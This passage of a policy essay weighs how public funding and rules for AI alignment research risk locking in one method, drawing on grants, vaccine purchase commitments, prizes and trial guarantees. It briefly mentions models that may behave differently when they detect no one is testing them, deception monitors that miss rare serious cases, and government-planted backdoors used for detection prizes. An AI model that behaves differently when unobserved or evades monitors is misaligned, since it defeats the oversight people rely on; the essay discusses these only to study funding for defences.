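The main result of a grant is often the researchers it trains. A doctoral student who spends several years on one kind of method will probably apply for funding to continue it, and later supervise students of their own. Suppose that each new grant adds one researcher to one of two methods, and that the probability of a method receiving the grant equals its share of existing researchers. On average, each method's share then stays at its starting level, however many grants follow.

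The effect of early grants depends on how many researchers are already in the field. If two methods have five researchers each and a funder gives the first method twenty grants, each adding one researcher, that method will have 25 of the 30 researchers. Its expected share then stays at 83%. If each method already had 500 researchers, the same grants would raise the first method's share only to 51%. The losing method survives in both cases, unlike in Arthur's model, but in the first it may have too few researchers to show how well it could work.

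Public grants for alignment research are most valuable in neglected areas, but a poor choice between methods would also do the most lasting damage there.

Tools have a similar effect. Both ARIA and DARPA ask for open-source software by default, which lets anyone reuse a project's work and makes its approach the easiest to start from. Benchmarks may matter more, because they are the standard for what counts as progress. DARPA wants interpretability methods measured against "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks", so a researcher would get no credit for explaining something the benchmark leaves out.

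In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 15 medical grant proposals to 142 evaluators at a leading medical school. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws in the latter. This suggests that experts in an established method may not favour it, contrary to the usual worry about reviewers, but that very unfamiliar ideas are still at a disadvantage. AISI's process may reduce that disadvantage, since its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans before the final review, although that help could also pull proposals towards what the staff already understood.

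### Public money beside private money

The public grants are large compared with the usual funding for independent alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder in the area, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is three times that amount, though it is spread over more than a year.

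These grants are small compared with the companies' resources. The leading developers do not publish separate budgets for safety research, and any figure would depend on what they counted, since some work, such as training on human feedback, makes a model both safer and easier to sell. But if OpenAI spent only 1% of its annualized revenue as of the end of 2025 on safety research, that would be more than $200 million a year, over five times the whole fund.

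How much research a grant can fund therefore depends on the method. At the prices Tice and colleagues paid for computing, the largest Alignment Project grant would cover 22 to 33 full training runs like those in their study of alignment pretraining. That is plenty to test a cheap idea on small models, but it would cover little of the cost of building a Scientist AI as capable as the best commercial systems. Public grants can fund early trials of such a method, but a company or a much larger public programme would have to pay for the later ones.

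For the same reason, these grants could not easily entrench a method across the whole industry. Developers converged on training with human feedback without any public mandate, and they can ignore a technique that governments favor. Grants have more influence over what universities study, and therefore over which alternative methods exist when developers want them.

The best argument for the grants is that they pay for work the market neglects. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a policy memo published a month before the Action Plan, argued that companies will fix failures their customers notice but underinvest in costly basic research with no immediate return. The memo proposed a consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, much like the one that followed. DARPA likewise says its challenges are underfunded because they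 lack a quick commercial payoff.

The argument is persuasive for the economics and complexity theory in the Alignment Project, which few companies would pay for. It is weaker for interpretability, since Anthropic has a well-known team working on it and another company, Goodfire, specialises in it. AI Forge's organisers also settled its challenges at a workshop with eight leading AI companies. Those companies are useful advisers because they know what they are not working on, but they are unlikely to suggest research that would make their own approach obsolete. Whether public money widens the field therefore depends on which topics funders choose. IAPS, a think tank, published a researcher's request that the DARPA programme take on topics "neglected by industry", such as how AI agents behave in large numbers.

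### What a five-year plan would have bought

Interpretability research shows how quickly a method's standing can change. For several years researchers generally believed that a single neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. They had good theoretical reason to expect this, since a network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each concept a direction instead of a neuron, so that no neuron belongs to a single concept. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is fully active, each of the other two gets a reading of −½, and the network can discard negative readings as noise.

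On this view, researchers first had to separate the features mixed together in individual neurons. By 2024 the leading tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at a time. A five-year programme fixed that year would have run until 2029, and would very probably have funded better autoencoders, benchmarks to compare them and students who knew how to train them.

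In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job when their positive and negative activity are treated separately. The following month, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If these findings hold for other models, much of the work to separate mixed concepts was unnecessary, at least for neurons.

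In a second change, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team would move away from trying to explain networks fully and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into ordinary text was going well. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

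Our imaginary programme would have been about halfway through when both changes came. Suppose there is a 25% chance each year that the field abandons the approach a programme was designed around. If the money goes out in five equal yearly payments, starting at once, the expected share spent before the change is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴)/5, or about 61%. The other 39% would fund an approach the field had abandoned. Not all of that would be wasted, because software for recording a model's activity is useful whichever theory is right, and the unmixing tools may still help with the signals that pass between layers, which do not divide naturally into neurons.

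AI Forge has already been more flexible than that. DARPA promised to revise its agenda every six months, and the second version, shown on GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* page, cut the interpretability challenges from five to two: detecting failures early enough to act, and establishing what caused them. The challenge about judging scientific results moved to a new research area called AI assurance.

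The new agenda resembles Anthropic's new priorities, with more attention to detecting problems and less to full explanation. This shift may be right in both cases. But if public funders and companies give up on full explanation at about the same time, few people will be left to pursue it, and an 18-month horizon suits a company better than a science. A rigid five-year programme would have kept funding that work after the companies lost interest. Nobody knows yet whether full explanation is impossible or only slow, so it is unclear whether that funding would have been a waste or a valuable safeguard.

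### Does targeted funding narrow a science?

The best evidence comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited proposals on specified topics. Scientists needed substantial funding to move even slightly from their usual subjects. Myers also found signs that the extra cost might be worth it, because more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants.

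If alignment researchers are similar, a modest grant programme will not draw many established researchers away from their preferred methods, so it is unlikely to narrow the field directly. It may be better at recruiting outsiders who can keep their own tools, as Bergemann and Morris are doing with economics. But the same reluctance to switch means that once a generation of students has specialised in a method, moving them to another will also be expensive.

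How a funder treats failure also seems to affect how widely scientists explore. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished ones funded by NIH grants. The institute chose people instead of projects, tolerated early failure and gave scientists years of freedom, while NIH grants had shorter review cycles and more fixed goals. The institute's scientists produced many more highly cited papers and took up more novel topics, but also had more flops. The funding was not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may reflect the institute's skill in picking people.

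Small, fast grants can also work, at least sometimes. Kraprayoon cites a National Science Foundation scheme of quick exploratory grants in which more than 10% of projects were linked to transformative results, but gives no comparable figure for ordinary grants.

This evidence points to a weakness in AI Forge's otherwise sensible design. Its 12-month projects protect the government from paying for an outdated method, but they also favour methods that can show results within a year. Cowan's buyer lost the better technology by judging it on too few trials. A university team may submit a revised idea in a later round if it fits the new challenges, so a slow method could get another chance, but support isn't guaranteed. Long grants to people who are free to change their methods would avoid both problems, but would give the funder less say over what it gets.

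## Ways to pay for safety before the best method is known

ARIA could cancel its £18 million competition cheaply because it had not yet signed a contract. Any government that supports safety methods also has to choose between committing now and waiting until it knows more. Researchers and policy writers disagree about which is riskier.

### The dispute over timing

In a 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, argued for waiting. "Regulation invites path dependency," he said, and his big concern is that early rules will lock society into a bad arrangement. He gave the example of AI systems that keep learning after release. Developers might achieve this by letting a model process far more text at once, in which case today's rules would need little change. They might instead let the model rewrite its own parameters as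 it works, which would create quite different risks. Anyone writing a detailed rule now would have to guess which method developers will use.

Ball makes an exception for problems that people can already define, such as protecting encryption against quantum computers. He opposed an early version of SB 53's stricter predecessor but came to support SB 53, partly because he concluded from new reasoning models that capabilities would rise quickly.

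Winter and Bullock (*Radical Optionality*, 2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on preparing for it. They agree with Ball that rules are "stickier" than people expect. But hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. The preparations they propose include reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, better pay for technical staff and more testing of models.

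This kind of preparation favours some safety methods over others. Winter and Bullock want governments to subsidise independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. A state that has hired hundreds of people to run evaluations will find it easier to write rules about evaluations than about proofs.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for starting early with practices known to be imperfect. AI companies release products quickly and improve them from experience, and he thinks they should treat their safety policies the same way, because mature risk management could otherwise take decades. He accepts that this is harder for governments, because every change to a law reopens a political fight and even handing the job to an agency is difficult to undo. He therefore suggests laws that require companies to publish their practices and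 perhaps have them audited, expert institutes with good budgets but few powers, and broad guidance for courts on lawsuits over AI harms. SB 53, which is meant to gather evidence, is close to the first of these. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president. His proposals leave most of the detail to companies like hers, though one would also expect that from somebody who thinks officials know too little to fill it in.

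The usual reply to Ball is that developers will not wait even if a government does. They choose methods every few months, and they settled on human feedback though no rule required it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, added that early rules let officials see what goes wrong and correct it, while a government that waits for clarity may never get it.

### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a government must choose between methods A and B and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. Committing to A now is worth 100 if A is better and 20 if it is not, so 60 on average. Waiting a year for evidence loses 15 in protection. If the evidence is perfect, the government always chooses correctly, so waiting is worth 100 − 15 = 85. If the evidence is right three times in four, waiting is worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − 15 = 65. Waiting is better than committing now only if the evidence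 is right more than about 69% of the time.

These figures treat the early commitment as permanent. If the government can instead commit to A now, learn over the year which method is better, and then switch at a cost *c*, it will need to switch half the time. Committing now is then worth 100 − *c*/2, ignoring any harm the wrong method does in the first year. That beats waiting for perfect evidence when *c* is below 30. The limit is still 30 if the evidence is right only three times in four, because committing is then worth 80 − *c*/2 and waiting is worth 65. In both cases, waiting loses 15 for certain, while committing now carries an even chance of having to pay *c*.

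Ball and Karnofsky can both be right in this example, since they disagree mainly about the size of *c*. Karnofsky has in mind a policy that a company can rewrite in an afternoon, while Ball is thinking of a statute, which is harder to change.

The example makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that evidence about B keeps arriving after the government has chosen A. If B's researchers lose their funding and nobody tests B, the government may never learn that it should switch, and committing is worth 60 again. The second is that B is as easy to adopt after a year's wait as before. If developers have all settled on A in the meantime, a government that waited must also pay *c* to move them to B. Waiting is then worth 85 − *c*/2, which is always 15 less than committing at once.

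A good instrument therefore keeps *c* low and keeps somebody testing the rivals.

### Performance rules and the need for a valid measure

A performance rule should keep *c* low, because a developer can change its method without anyone changing the law. But the rule needs a measure of the result that remains valid when the method changes. California's furniture rule was formally a performance rule, yet its flawed test pushed manufacturers towards one solution. Measuring the result is harder for AI safety, because a laboratory could burn a whole chair, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how a model will behave once it is more capable and can detect that no one is testing it.

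Even with a perfect measure of safety, a rule can fail because it applies to the wrong firm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the final product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety.

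The following example fits the simplest version of their model. Let *g* be the safety the developer builds in and *s* the safety of the finished product. With an equal split of revenue, the developer earns 2*s* − *g*² and the specialist earns 2*s* − (*s* − *g*)².

| Rule | Developer adds | Safety of finished product | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
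| Finished product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must add 1.1 and finished product must reach 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

Products reach a safety level of 2 without a floor, but a floor of 1.6 on the specialist alone makes them less safe. The developer knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 1.6, alone if necessary, so it stops paying for safety. With floors on both firms, safety rises and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

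The model assumes that customers pay more for a safer product and that the regulator can measure its safety directly, which favors performance rules. Its results are still a reason to be careful with rules that bind only companies that build on other firms' AI models.

Where no valid measure of safety exists, Winter and Bullock suggest requiring companies to manage their risks but letting them largely decide how. The EU's code and SB 53 mostly work this way. But officials then have to judge whether a company is managing its risks well or only documenting them well, which is difficult for the same reason that measuring safety is.

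### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Governments can also pay for results instead of requiring them. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, uses the term "pull" funding for prizes, purchase commitments and other funding that pays for verified outcomes. It contrasts this with "push" funding, such as grants, which pays for work whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding appeals to a government that does not know which method is best, because the government does not have to choose one in advance.

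The best-documented purchase commitment paid for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that this bacterium was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, launched the scheme in 2009.

Under the terms in Gavi's *How it works*, a manufacturer had to promise a yearly supply for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received part of the $1.5 billion, in proportion to how much it promised of the 200 million doses that poor countries were expected to need each year. A firm promising 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the total, was entitled to $375 million. Gavi paid this out as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses, so the firm got about $7 for each of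 those. An independent committee checked that each vaccine met a published specification.

Tying the money to promised supply was important because, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments*, a plain subsidy per dose would have let a monopolist build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly. All three helped to design the scheme, so they know it well but are not neutral judges of it.

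Gavi's *1st supply agreements*, a page that covers all five rounds, records who received the money.

| Agreement signed | Supplier | Doses promised per year | Money from the fund | Highest base price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | GSK | 30 million | $225 million | $3.50 |
| March 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | $225 million | $3.50 |
| December 2011 | GSK | 18 million | $135 million | $3.50 |
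| December 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | $135 million | $3.50 |
| July 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $180 million | $3.40 |
| July 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $195 million | $3.40 |
| April 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $142.5 million | $2.95 |
| June 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $75 million | $2.00 |

By 2018 the vaccine was reaching nearly half of the young children in the 73 eligible countries, a slightly higher share than in the rest of the world. Gavi (2020) estimated that the vaccine would have prevented more than 700,000 deaths by the end of 2020.

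It is uncertain how much of this the commitment caused. Christopher Snyder told Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* that companies would probably have developed the vaccine anyway, because rich countries paid well for it. Gavi also spent $3.3 billion on the vaccine in addition to the fund. The best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. This compares only two vaccines, but the gap is large. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised at the slower pace.

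The scheme's record on keeping the market open to new manufacturers is mixed. GSK and Pfizer, which already had vaccines close to market when it began, received $1.24 billion of the $1.5 billion. UNICEF, which handled the purchasing, left some demand unfilled in each of the first four rounds to attract new manufacturers. One, the Serum Institute, entered after ten years, with a price about 30% below the previous lowest. The reserved money may have helped to attract it, although it had also received substantial push funding.

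All three firms made the same general kind of vaccine, the kind the scheme had targeted. The commitment encouraged suppliers of a known product to compete, and nobody had to choose between different ways of preventing the disease.

### Products that are close and products that are distant

Economists first proposed purchase commitments for products that did not yet exist, especially a malaria vaccine. According to Statecraft, the sponsors preferred a pneumococcal vaccine because a malaria scheme might have attracted ten times the usual investment and still failed. Safety methods for very capable AI systems are more like the malaria vaccine, because even heavy investment might not produce them.

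Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) show in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that products close to completion need different contracts from distant ones. When a product is close to completion, the buyer can see what it is getting and mainly has to pay for factories. When a product is distant, the buyer also has to pay for research, and nobody can yet write a complete specification, so a firm might produce something that meets the written terms but is of no use.

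Suppose donors lock $100 million in a fund that they can release only by buying a product that meets the specification. A useful product would cost $40 million to research and would earn $10 million without the fund. A useless product that also meets the specification would cost nothing to develop. The donors would still be tempted to buy the useless one, because buying it unlocks the money and they can bargain with the firm over how to divide it. If they split it equally, the firm makes $50 million from the useless product and $20 million from the useful one (10 + 50 − 40), so it develops the useless one.

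The remedy is to make the countries that use the vaccine pay a small part of the price. They will not pay even a little for a worthless vaccine, so the firm earns nothing by making one and does the research instead. Kremer and colleagues call this payment a "kill switch".

A co-payment would work less well for AI safety than for vaccines, because a health ministry can find out whether a vaccine prevents pneumonia. A developer that pays a tenth of the price of a deception monitor will soon notice if the monitor slows its models down, but may not notice for years that it misses rare and serious cases. The developer might even prefer a useless monitor that never raises an alarm. The co-payment would have to come from somebody who bears the cost of a failure, perhaps an insurer or a hospital that relies on the model.

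Ho and Taylor (2021), in *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development*, similarly recommend advance market commitments for fields where the basic research is done, the milestones are clear and several competitors are ready. Some AI safety products, such as filters against known types of misuse, meet that description, but interpretability tools that could establish whether a model is deceiving people do not.

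The specification of a purchase commitment could also cause lock-in. Kremer and colleagues warn that firms with a product near completion have the strongest reason to lobby for terms that admit their own approach and exclude their rivals'. They suggest having several groups design commitments for different targets and compete for the money. Politicians also tend to favour products near completion, because a more distant one may bring benefits only after they have left office.

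Reserving money for later entrants reduces the danger of lock-in. But it also shrinks the reward for the first firm to succeed, so fewer firms may try to develop a product that is still far off.

### Proposals for AI safety prizes

Several proposals would use pull funding for AI safety. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for major breakthroughs, for instance in interpretability, so that safety work could make people rich as capabilities work does. Delaney's July 2026 post, *AI safety prizes*, recommends paying after the fact for the work that made the most progress. Delaney thinks prizes suit problems where nobody can predict the winner and anyone can easily verify the solution.

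AI safety often meets the first condition but rarely the second. Another proposal, *Pulling on AI safety with money*, concedes that competitors would concentrate on whatever the organisers specified, so the organisers need to choose the target carefully. A large prize for the best score on a safety benchmark could steer the field more strongly than China's pass marks, because developers only need to reach a pass mark.

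Results are easiest to verify when the funder already knows the answer. For example, a government could train models with hidden backdoors and pay any team that finds them, whatever method it uses. The winning technique might catch only the kinds of backdoor the government thought of, so the government would need to change the models regularly and keep some kinds secret.

Prizes in other fields have a reasonable record. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 of them. Organisers had awarded twelve in full, after a median of three years, and one in part. Two had ended without an award and three were still running. The list gives examples and is not a random sample, so it probably overstates how often prizes succeed.

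A team without savings cannot work for three years on the chance of a reward. Prizes also do little for early research that mostly benefits other people, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that public grants remain essential for such research. Pull funding such as prizes is better suited to later work, when several teams have results and the government wants to find out which of them is right.

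### Backing several methods at once

A government that can afford it may pay for rival methods in parallel. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is the standard example. It backed three main types of vaccine, with two manufacturers for each.

| Type | How it works | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger RNA | Gives cells temporary instructions for making a viral protein | Moderna; Pfizer with BioNTech |
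| Viral vector | Uses a harmless virus to carry the instructions | AstraZeneca; Johnson & Johnson |
| Protein | Delivers the viral protein itself | Novavax; Sanofi with GSK |

Before the covid-19 pandemic, no regulator had licensed a messenger RNA vaccine for people. Yet two vaccines of that type were the first to win American authorisation, in December 2020, while Novavax's protein vaccine, based on a much older technique, was not authorised until July 2022. A government that had funded only the most established type would have waited the longest for a vaccine.

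Funding several types of vaccine gives a better chance of at least one success than funding the same number of vaccines of one type. Suppose each type independently has an even chance of working, and vaccines of the same type succeed or fail together. Six vaccines of one type then give a 50% chance of at least one success, whereas two of each of three types give 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. A portfolio of AI safety methods needs the same kind of variety. By Dung and Mai's analysis, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training mostly fail under the same conditions, so funding all three adds less variety than the number of methods suggests.

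Paying for likely failures was easy to justify for vaccines. Snyder and his co-authors put the social value of one course of a Covid vaccine at roughly $6,000, while even the most expensive cost about $60. Warp Speed also combined push funding, which pays for development, with pull funding, which pays for results. Pfizer's contract promised about $2 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine won approval, while manufacturers such as Moderna received public money for development as well. Kremer and colleagues describe the programme's contracts as varying widely, although Ho and Taylor write as though the whole programme paid only for success.

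AI safety has no equivalent of the large clinical trials that showed, within months and with tens of thousands of volunteers, which vaccines prevented illness, so that the government could buy more of those. Without such a comparison, parallel funding can continue for years without anyone learning which method to keep. It can also spread money too thinly, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with only one demonstration plant for each alternative to light-water reactors.

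### Paying for a fixed number of trials

A cheaper way to protect a rival method is to commit in advance to a fixed number of trials and judge the results only when all of them are finished. In the earlier example, method B succeeded 60% of the time and method A only 50%, but a buyer who gave up on B as soon as its failures outnumbered its successes dropped it two times out of three.

With ten guaranteed trials, the buyer can drop B in two ways. If B has more failures than successes after the ten trials, which happens with probability 16.6%, the buyer drops it at once. Otherwise the buyer continues under the old rule and may drop B later. The chance of a later drop is 2/3 if successes and failures are tied, and it is multiplied by another 2/3 for each success B is ahead. With six successes and four failures, B is two ahead, so the chance is (2/3)³, or about 30%. Weighting these chances by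 the probability of each record and summing them adds 24.5 percentage points, so the total probability that the buyer drops B is about 41%.

For an even number of trials *n*, the chance of losing B simplifies to P(*S* < *n*/2) + ⅔ P(*S* ≤ *n*/2), where *S* is the number of successes.

| Guaranteed trials | Chance that the buyer drops the better method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 29% |
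| 50 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |

If people will use the chosen method many times, a promise to try B ten times risks little compared with its possible benefit. If B is worse and succeeds only 40% of the time, the ten trials lose at most one success on average compared with using A. If B is better, the promise keeps it from being dropped in 26 more cases out of 100, and each later use in those cases gains a tenth of a success on average. If B is equally likely to be better or worse, the expected gain makes up for the expected loss after about 40 further uses.

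Trials help much less when the methods have similar success rates. If B succeeds 52% of the time, ten guaranteed trials reduce the chance of losing it only from 92% to 86%, though losing it also matters less because the methods perform similarly.

Some AI safety methods are cheap enough to test at full scale. Ten full training runs with alignment pretraining would cost about as much as one average grant from the Alignment Project. A full-scale Scientist AI would be too expensive, and a poor result from a small version might be due to its size rather than a flaw in the idea.

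The funder also has to keep the promise when early results are bad. Officials look foolish if they keep paying for a method after three failures, and they are rarely blamed for stopping, because nobody sees what the method would have become. Stopping would be harder if the contract fixed the number of trials, the tests and the judges before the first result came in. The judges should include somebody with no stake in either method.

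### Expiry dates, reviews and equivalent methods

A government can also write its rules so that the methods they require are easier to replace. An expiry date ends a rule unless somebody renews it. A scheduled review requires officials to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force. An equivalence clause lets a developer use another method if it can show that the method works at least as well.

Winter and Bullock would rather have rules that an agency can update than figures fixed in a statute. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. If the bill had passed, changing its $100 million threshold would have taken a new law. Winter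 and Bullock accept that giving such decisions to an agency makes them less democratic, and would limit the agency's powers and have elected politicians oversee it.

They also recommend conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a dangerous capability. This avoids committing early to a remedy for a problem that may never arise. But someone still has to choose the test that triggers the rule, and that test can go out of date.

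Review clauses often don't cover the most important choices. The EU's AI Act gives officials considerable power to change its annexes and procedures but keeps its central definitions fixed. Under one of these definitions, the law regulates individual models rather than companies, and Winter and Bullock report that it is already unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

AI rules are too recent to show whether such clauses prevent lock-in. Older cases are a better guide, and they are not very encouraging. A fixed review date might have forced California's furniture bureau to respond publicly to the 1985 evidence against its fire test. But it would not have changed the balance of lobbying, and the bureau could still have reviewed the test and kept it.

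An expiry date is stronger because the rule ends if no one acts, but this also means a useful federal rule could lapse simply because legislators were busy. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Firms may also hesitate to invest in a method whose legal value ends in three years, since unreliable government demand cost some of the Orange Book's suppliers money. An expiry date works better for a rule that names a particular test than for one that sets a general duty, because the duty can continue while officials replace the test.

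Equivalence clauses fail when using them is expensive or embarrassing. Exemptions were expensive for developers of unusual reactors, and some defence managers found Ada waivers embarrassing. Officials can also remove the clauses, as China's drafters did in 2025.

The first developer to prove that a new method is equivalent to the established one does expensive work that later users get for free. A government could pay for that first assessment, as it pays for research through grants, and require the reviewing agency to give a decision and written reasons by a fixed date. This would lower the legal part of the cost of switching methods, but not the cost of retraining staff and rebuilding tools, which may be larger after several years of using one method.
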